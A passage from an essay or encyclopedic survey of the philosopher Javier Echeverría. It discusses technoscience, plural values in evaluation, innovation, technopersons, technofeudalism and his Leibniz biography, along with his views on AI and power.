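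This criterion is too weak on its own, because Galileo could not have seen the moons of Jupiter without a telescope, and nobody would call him a technoscientist. In his 1997 essay *La filosofía de la ciencia a finales del siglo XX*, Echeverría cites the American philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argues that new data require ever more powerful instruments, a process he calls technological escalation. This shows that science has become more dependent on instruments, but it doesn't establish the point at which science becomes technoscience. The distinction must rest on the other half of the definition. Technoscience, as Ambrosini summarises it, is also an economic, legal, political and sometimes military practice, and it involves people with different interests and values. Even this difference is partly a matter of degree, since Galileo had patrons and sold the military advantages of his telescope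 to Venice, but he had no investors, patent lawyers or programme managers directing his research.

One objection to the word "technoscience" is that it blurs a distinction worth keeping. Scientists try to find out what is true, while engineers try to make something work. Some true theories have no practical use, and engineers can build a bridge with a false theory if it is accurate enough. People who get used to one word for both activities may start to judge research only by its usefulness. The 1997 essay gives some grounds for this worry because it introduces "technoscience" as a term that breaks with the traditional separation of science and technology.

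Echeverría later replied that he keeps science, technique and technology as separate categories and adds technoscience as a fourth that arose at a particular time. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he has merged science and technology. It also separates him from writers who use "technoscience" for science of every period.

But he weakens the reply himself in the article on innovation, where he writes that scientists now observe, measure, publish and even teach through screens, and that science is not feasible without information technology. If relying on information technology were enough to make research technoscientific, hardly any current research would count as science in the older sense, and the distinction would interest only historians. He needs to say that a mathematician who types up a proof on a laptop, with no product or sponsor in view, is still doing science. His definition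 allows this if it gives economic and military aims as much weight as computers.

### Values as functions

People with such different interests who take part in research will judge it by different standards. *El pluralismo axiológico de la ciencia* opens with a view Echeverría opposes, that philosophers of science should be interested only in values connected with knowledge, such as truth, coherence, simplicity and predictive power. He does not dispute that these values are important, but he treats Kuhn's list of five such values (accuracy, consistency, generality, simplicity and fruitfulness) as the beginning of a much longer one.

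*Ciencia y valores* (2002) sorts the remaining values into several overlapping subsystems. Technical values include efficiency and ease of use, and economic values include profitability. There are also military, political, legal, ecological, aesthetic and moral values. The method does not depend on the exact number of subsystems.

Echeverría also argues that the aims of science depend on its values. Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, among others, took science to have a goal, roughly the truth or a closer approach to it, and judged methods by how well they served that goal. In Echeverría's view, people pursue truth because they already value it, and a laboratory that also values profit or national security will set itself other goals. If there are several basic values, then science has no single aim.

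The article on teaching shows how the theory works in detail. Someone teaches something to somebody else, with certain instruments, in a certain situation, from given starting conditions and with some objective. The action has results, and also further consequences that may go beyond the objective. That makes nine components, counting teacher and pupil separately. (Echeverría says nine in one place and ten in others, apparently because he sometimes includes the system of values itself, which people can also evaluate and revise.)

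In this scheme, a value works like a function in mathematics. "Precision", for example, yields a judgment of good or bad only when someone applies it to a component, such as an instrument or a result. If *v* is a value and *e* a component, *v(e)* is the degree to which that component satisfies that value. A full evaluation requires filling in a table with values along one side and components along the other.

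In his example of a mathematics lesson, much of the table is already filled in before the lesson begins. The teacher has qualified, the pupils have passed the previous year, and the authorities have approved the syllabus. Examinations assess the results, but an evaluation also has to include other effects, such as whether the lesson also taught the pupils to work together or put them off mathematics for good. Schools use "education in values" to mean moral instruction, but on his account a teacher who gets pupils to care about rigour is educating them in values too.

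Echeverría holds that people normally use such a table to reject options that fall below a minimum on a value that matters to them, rather than to find the option with the highest total. In the example below, a laboratory compares three pesticides, A, B and C, with scores from 0 to 10. The figures are invented and do not come from his books.

| Value and the component it applies to | Minimum | A | B | C |
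|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the tests (instruments) | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Efficiency in killing pests (results) | 5 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Low price (results) | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmlessness to other species (further consequences) | 6 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| **Total** | | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| **Total if harmlessness counts three times** | | 33 | 38 | 42 |
| **Screening** | | fails | passes | fails |

If the laboratory simply added up the scores, it would choose A, which poisons everything in the field. Counting harmlessness three times drops A to last place, but then C wins, and C kills hardly any pests. Other weights would favour B, but a sum still lets a high score on one value make up for a low score on another. Requiring a minimum score on each value prevents this. It rules out A as too harmful and C as useless, leaving B, which has no outstanding score except perhaps on harmlessness.

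The economist Herbert Simon called this way of choosing "satisficing". It is slightly at odds with Echeverría's admiration for Leibniz, whose God compares all possible worlds and creates the best one. The cover text of the 1995 book describes an axiology governed by a version of Leibniz's principle of the best, but in 2001 Echeverría was writing about what is good enough.

If several pesticides pass the screening, the laboratory needs some further preference to choose among them, perhaps by maximising after all within the acceptable set. The more serious problem is who sets the minimums. A manufacturer content with a 2 for harmlessness would let A through, and nothing in the table would prove the manufacturer wrong. Echeverría expects such conflicts and says that the table is not static, since people revise their values as they go along. The table does help to locate the disagreement, because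 the manufacturer and an ecologist can agree on every score and see that they differ over one minimum.

*Ciencia del bien y el mal* (2007) extends this plural approach from science and technology to goods and evils in general. Here too, no single good ranks above all others, and an action can do good in one respect and harm in another.

### Is efficiency the central value of technology?

Quintanilla gave the most developed Spanish alternative. In 1989 he defined techniques as systems of human actions that transform concrete objects to obtain a valuable result efficiently. Echeverría calls the definition precise and rigorous, and particularly likes that it identifies a technology with what people do rather than with the devices they use. But he disagrees with Quintanilla's view that efficiency is the most important objective value in technology, comparable to truth in scientific knowledge.

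Efficiency is an attractive criterion because two engineers with opposed politics can agree on which of two pumps moves more water for the same electricity. Quintanilla's definition also allows for other values, since the result has to be valuable. On one reading, society decides, by whatever values it has, which results are worth having, and technologists then look for the most efficient way to get them.

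Echeverría replies that efficiency is only one technical value, alongside usefulness and usability, and that technical values are only one kind of value. He thinks the comparison with truth does not support Quintanilla's position, because he denies that truth is the only value that governs science. He also thinks the definition should not leave "valuable" in the background. He similarly criticizes the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who in 1939 defined technique as the reform of nature to satisfy human needs. Because people also develop technologies to meet demands and desires that do not stem from needs, Echeverría prefers to speak of satisfying values.

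The pesticides show why the division of labour is hard to maintain. Pesticide A achieves the chosen result, killing pests, better than its rivals, but it is unacceptable because it also kills bees, which nobody intended. A defender of Quintanilla could count the dead bees as unwanted output, and so as inefficiency. But someone would then have to decide how many dead bees outweigh a saved harvest, and efficiency cannot settle that question because measuring it now depends on the answer. Echeverría's argument is stronger on this point. Quintanilla's single measure still has the advantage that it can rank all the options that remain once the unacceptable ones are removed, which Echeverría's method cannot do.

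## Innovation, technopersons and artificial intelligence (2008–2026)

After directing the Instituto de Filosofía in Madrid, Echeverría returned to the UPV/EHU as an Ikerbasque research professor, in 2007 at the earliest, since the Basque government created Ikerbasque that year. He still held the post in March 2016, when *La tecnologización de los sentidos humanos plantea un desafío de gran envergadura* (Aguirre Sorondo, 2016) listed him as an Ikerbasque researcher attached to one of the university's sociology departments. Its biographical note also lists his 1997 Euskadi research prize.

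On 20 January 2019, the feast day that San Sebastián celebrates with drumming, the university's local campus gave Echeverría its Tambor universitario, or "university drum". In his speech, Casado da Rocha called him a "game changer", a player who hears the next move before anyone else. Casado da Rocha thought it was no coincidence that such a person had started to write about innovation.

### Innovation as a process

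Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have distinguished invention from innovation. Someone invents a thing, and it becomes an innovation when other people take it up. Echeverría discussed the social side of this in *La luz de la luciérnaga* (2012), written with the Basque sociologist Ander Gurrutxaga, and presented a general theory in *El arte de innovar* (2017). Echeverría Ezponda (2017), in *Tecnociencias e innovaciones*, a conference paper, condenses the theory into two definitions:

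- Innovations are interactive processes that generate something new, transformative and valuable in particular environments and systems.
- Novations are what results from innovations, including the later consequences.

A vaccine, for example, is a novation, while the innovation is the whole process in which researchers, manufacturers, regulators, doctors and patients develop it and bring it into use. Echeverría puts processes first, whereas most studies of innovation concentrate on products. He follows Nicholas Rescher, who sees things as the results of processes and a process as a structured sequence of stages.

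The definition mentions interaction because no agent innovates alone. Echeverría takes two models from the Danish economist Bengt-Åke Lundvall. In one, scientific research pushes new products towards the market. In the other, "doing, using, interacting", workers and users change things as they use them. In *El arte de innovar*, an interview in a Colombian journal with the same title as the book, Echeverría (2019) adds that the agents matter more than the results and that most innovative proposals fail. By his definition an innovation has already generated something valuable, so the proposals that fail are attempts at innovation rather than innovations.

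This has consequences for policy, some of which he leaves the reader to draw. Research spending and patents are indicators of innovation in Lundvall's first model, but they miss most of the innovation in the second. If nurses find a better way to hand over patients between shifts and other hospitals copy it, neither figure changes. An agency that expects most proposals to fail should not judge a programme by whether each project worked, and it has good reason to fund several different attempts at the same problem.

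Echeverría also refuses to treat innovation as good in itself. In an interview with the Argentine newspaper *Página/12*, he recalled that Schumpeter described it as creative destruction (Porta, 2016). For most of history people feared innovators as revolutionaries, and innovation became something everyone is supposed to want only in recent decades. Because novations include later consequences, an evaluation that stops at sales or jobs is incomplete. He supports the European Union's requirement that researchers it funds publish their results openly. But he considers a country technoscientific only when private investors pay for more than half of its research, and he wants governments to regulate how companies produce knowledge too. He does not explain how governments could do this without removing companies' reason to invest.

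### How wide is the concept?

The *Oslo Manual*, the OECD's guide to measuring innovation, distinguished four types in its 2005 edition. Echeverría adds a fifth from Schumpeter, the opening of new markets, and finds all five in the history of philosophy:

| Type of innovation | Counterpart in philosophy |
|---|---|
| Product | A new concept or system, such as Leibniz's theory of monads |
| Process | A new method, such as Descartes's methodical doubt |
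| Organisational | Universities and school systems built on a philosophy |
| Marketing | Spreading a philosophy through a new medium, such as print |
| New market | Introducing Darwinism or Marxism to another country |

Applied to human affairs, this broad concept of innovation still excludes inventions that nobody adopts. One example is Leibniz's geometric characteristic, which Echeverría researched. It was new, but it did not convince Huygens, Leibniz never published it, and topology later developed without it. Leibniz's calculus was an innovation because mathematicians across Europe took it up. An innovation must also be "transformative", so a new telephone that does not change how people use telephones does not qualify. Novelty is relative to a system, so the same doctrine can be routine in one country and an innovation in another.

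Echeverría's definition of innovation is difficult to apply to nature. Ambrosini points out that his "naturalized" conception allows for innovations without human participation, and the Spanish version of the review, *Perspectiva Javier Echeverría, desde la tecnociencia a las tecnopersonas*, places them at every scale from the macrocosm to the nanocosm. A mutation that lets bacteria survive an antibiotic fits the definition fairly well, since it is new, transforms the population and is useful to the bacteria. A new star also transforms its surroundings, but it is hard to say for whom it is valuable.

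The difficulty comes from Echeverría's theory of values, in which a value yields a judgment only when someone applies it. If innovation in nature requires someone to apply a value, most of the inanimate universe does not innovate. If it doesn't, the word "valuable" in the definition excludes nothing, and almost any lasting change counts as an innovation. The concept seems safest when restricted to living things and what they make.

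### Technopersons

In *Tecnopersonas* (2020), Echeverría and Lola S. Almendros, a philosopher at the CSIC's Instituto de Filosofía, examine what technoscience does to people. Technopersons are natural or legal persons whose identity, functions and interactions are shaped or partly constituted by computerised systems (Di Gregori 2024, reviewing the Argentine edition). The idea follows the scheme of the three environments, in which people are living bodies in the first, citizens in the second and technopersons in the third.

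The book distinguishes three kinds:

- Human beings who depend on computerised technology for many of their everyday actions. Organisations can be technopersons in a similar way.
- Robots and software that simulate or enhance human mental capacities.
- Characters from books, films, cartoons or video games who serve as icons for the other two kinds.

The kinds of technoperson overlap. A YouTuber, for instance, is a user who has also constructed a character. The authors also treat being a technoperson as a matter of degree.

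Suppose a woman joins a social network. She chooses a username, clicks "Accept" and decorates a page whose format she cannot change. She also has a bank card, two email addresses and an account at work. Because one person can have several of these, Echeverría says that there are many more technopersons than people. An administrator can alter or delete her page remotely. The company holds data about her that she has never seen, and the page may outlive her. Echeverría compares such a profile to a mask, the original meaning of the Latin *persona*.

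However, it is unclear whether the technoperson is the woman or her profile. By the definition it is the woman, since the network shapes her. Yet the authors also hold that technopersons lack self-consciousness, the trait they use to distinguish persons in the modern philosophical sense, and this is true of the profile but plainly false of the woman. Di Gregori repeats both uses, describing technopersons in one place as persons and in another as mere systems of data linked to persons. Echeverría was clearer in 2017, when he wrote that each person usually "supports" several technopersons. This wording allows one to say that an error in the profile harms the woman without equating her with the profile.

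The book uses many other "techno" words, such as "technotime" and "technodeath". One reviewer found "technoperson" well argued but was not convinced that all the others were necessary. The authors had anticipated this objection and joked that they abuse "techno" because it abuses us.

Echeverría's politics has changed somewhat since 1999, when he hoped the lords of the air might join a new social contract. He and Almendros now call for a rebellion of the users. They want to extend the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 to the networks, create public clouds under public management, and set up an independent judiciary for the third environment. The public clouds are the most practical of these ideas because a government could build one without the companies' consent. The rebellion is the least certain, and Echeverría said in 2019 that he had not yet seen the users of any social network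 dare to confront its owners.

### Artificial intelligence

Echeverría rejects technological determinism, the view that technologies develop by their own logic and people can only adapt. He told Aguirre Sorondo that the need to wash is cultural, and that a shower makes it easier to satisfy but does not create it. In his view, new technologies generate new needs without determining them. In the same interview he spoke of an "expanded" human being, who gains new capacities without losing the old ones, and denied that digital technology was producing a new human being.

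This explains his hostility to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. Some transhumanists forecast that artificial intelligence and information technology will produce a new human species. In *Tecnociencias e innovaciones* he calls this forecast a "performative hypothesis", because it is both a purported explanation of advances in AI and a plan of action. He concludes that critics must oppose the plan with actions as well as arguments. He did not develop the criticism there, but he and Almendros returned to it in 2020 and wrote that they would rather die than be turned into robots.

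Calling a forecast a plan does not show that it is false. If anything, a plan with enough money behind it is more likely to come true. Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast about the number of components on a chip became a timetable that the industry followed for decades. By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. This makes the assumptions about machine ability behind the forecast of a new human species much more credible than in 2017, although it does not show that such a species will follow.

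Echeverría's argument works better against the claim that the transhumanist future is inevitable. If the forecast depends on people carrying out a plan, other people can try to stop them. Whether they should is a question about values, and on his own pluralist theory, showing that the forecast is a plan cannot settle it.

Echeverría connects AI with power more specifically through the binary code that computers run. In a 1937 thesis, the American engineer Claude Shannon showed that electrical circuits obey the algebra of logic. Current flows through two switches in series only when the first *and* the second are closed, and through two in parallel when the first *or* the second is. Engineers can therefore build circuits that perform logical operations, and Echeverría sees the binary code that runs on them as a step towards the universal language that Leibniz imagined. Orders in older kinds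 of writing need a reader to carry them out, whereas a machine can carry out a program's instructions by running it. He infers that whoever controls this new writing has a new kind of power, which he calls "technopower".

In the 2019 interview he said that technoscientific companies and agencies, including military ones, control knowledge and so have a large say in where the world is heading. He gave artificial intelligence as a good example. His point about companies still holds, since private firms now build the most capable AI systems. He contrasted this knowledge with the mere opinion that social networks generate, and said he paid no attention to fake news. But he also called the networks' capacity to spread lies alarming, so the contrast is less sharp than he suggested.

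Echeverría discussed AI again in his contribution to an exhibition in Madrid in autumn 2022. In the accompanying book, *Ciudad adentro en la galaxia rural*, Tono Martínez reports that Echeverría favoured social innovation and collective resistance by citizens in response to intrusion by AI and the growing trade in personal data.

In early August 2026, Echeverría went to Montevideo for an event on AI at the Universidad de la República. Barrios (2026), in *“Somos tecnosiervos” y “en el espacio electrónico no hay libertad”*, reports his view that users are "technovassals" or "technoserfs", that electronic space is a system of domination without freedom, and that it now governs major strategic decisions and war.

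Taken literally, "no freedom" is too strong, because people do many things online that nobody orders them to do. Echeverría made the same point in 2017. The statement makes more sense if freedom means having no master, as it does in the republican tradition of political thought, where a serf with a lenient lord is still unfree. Echeverría seems to have something like this in mind, since in 2016 he compared the struggle against the lords of the air to the struggle against slavery.

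### Feudalism or capitalism?

Echeverría called the third environment neo-feudal in the 1990s, long before "technofeudalism" became a popular term. Others, including the French economist Cédric Durand and the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis, have since turned the comparison into an economic thesis. Velásquez (2025) interviewed Durand about the "technofeudal hypothesis" in *Desborde reaccionario del capitalismo*, and Varoufakis argues that power has passed from high finance to the owners of "cloud capital". Critics reply that the platforms are ordinary capitalist businesses. The writer Evgeny Morozov, for example, argued in 2022 that a company like Google invests heavily and sells a product for profit, as capitalists always have.

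Echeverría comes closest to answering this in his conversation with Porta, which predates most of the debate. He says there that the technoscientific revolution created a new kind of capitalism, "technocapitalism", and also stands by the feudal metaphor "radically". The two descriptions are compatible if capitalism describes how the companies make money and feudalism describes how they rule.

Extending his 1994 argument about television viewers, he claims that users now produce the economic value that workers produced in industrial economies. Users also reveal their tastes, which gives the companies free market research. He is surely partly right, but he does not measure how much of the value users produce, and the companies also employ many well-paid engineers.

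On the political side, he points out that users must click "Accept" or be shut out, and that by accepting they submit to rules that hardly anyone reads and no parliament has passed. He asks where Facebook's parliament is, and suggests that Mark Zuckerberg should stand for election by the users. These points alone may not justify comparing such companies to rulers, since insurers also offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts and nobody elects the head of a car company. But the platforms also decide what users may say to each other and can expel them without a trial, powers that a car company does not have over its customers. Expulsion, which Echeverría made central to his account in 2017, is the best reason for the comparison.

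His own evidence also supports the critics. He recalls that the lords of the air in 1999 were Microsoft, Nokia and Ericsson. By 2016 Nokia and Ericsson had lost their place, Apple had overtaken Microsoft, and Google and Facebook had risen. He replies that only the balance of power among the lords had changed, which is fair from the point of view of a user who always has some lord. Still, the turnover shows that users, unlike serfs, can leave. He also calls all these companies great innovators and cites Schumpeter's view that innovation is the essence of capitalism.

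Of the two terms Echeverría used in Montevideo, "technovassal" is the more accurate. He notes that a person can be a subject of both Facebook and Google. A medieval vassal could also swear loyalty to several lords, by an act of acceptance similar to the click Echeverría describes, whereas a serf was usually born into bondage to one lord.

### The arch-philosopher

While writing about technopersons, Echeverría was also preparing a biography of Leibniz, *Leibniz, el archifilósofo* (2023), which has 381 pages in six chronological chapters. The invented title means that Leibniz was more than a philosopher. He was also a judge, librarian, diplomat, historian and mining engineer, and Echeverría argues that he was doing philosophy in these occupations too, and even in conversation with princesses at court. Leibniz's motto for this was *theoria cum praxi*, "theory with practice", which he gave to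 the scientific academy he founded in Berlin. Echeverría had already adopted the motto in 2017, when he said that a philosophy of technoscience had to be active.

The chronological order also has a scholarly purpose. Echeverría thinks it a mistake to mix texts from different periods of Leibniz's life, because Leibniz was always developing his system. Scholars need to know when each concept arose, when Leibniz told somebody about it and when, if ever, he published it. Echeverría had followed this rule with the drafts on geometry, and now extended it to all of Leibniz's work.

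Reviewers received the book warmly. One compared it with Maria Rosa Antognazza's standard biography in English, which traces Leibniz's many activities to a single master project, and recommended reading the two together. Echeverría gives more weight to circumstances, such as a plague or a flooded mine, that made Leibniz rethink his principles. Another reviewer, whom Echeverría thanks for reading drafts, warned that biographers can mistake accidents for reasons, though he thought Echeverría had avoided this. He also granted that telling the story of Leibniz's thinking leaves it somewhat lacking in unity. This is a real drawback, because the order in which Leibniz arrived at the theory of monads does not show whether the theory is coherent.

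In the 2019 interview, Echeverría described himself as "heuristically Leibnizian", meaning that he uses Leibniz's ideas because they are fertile, without asking anyone to believe in monads. He said that Leibniz helps more than any other classical philosopher to make sense of the twenty-first century, but that hardly anyone has read him.
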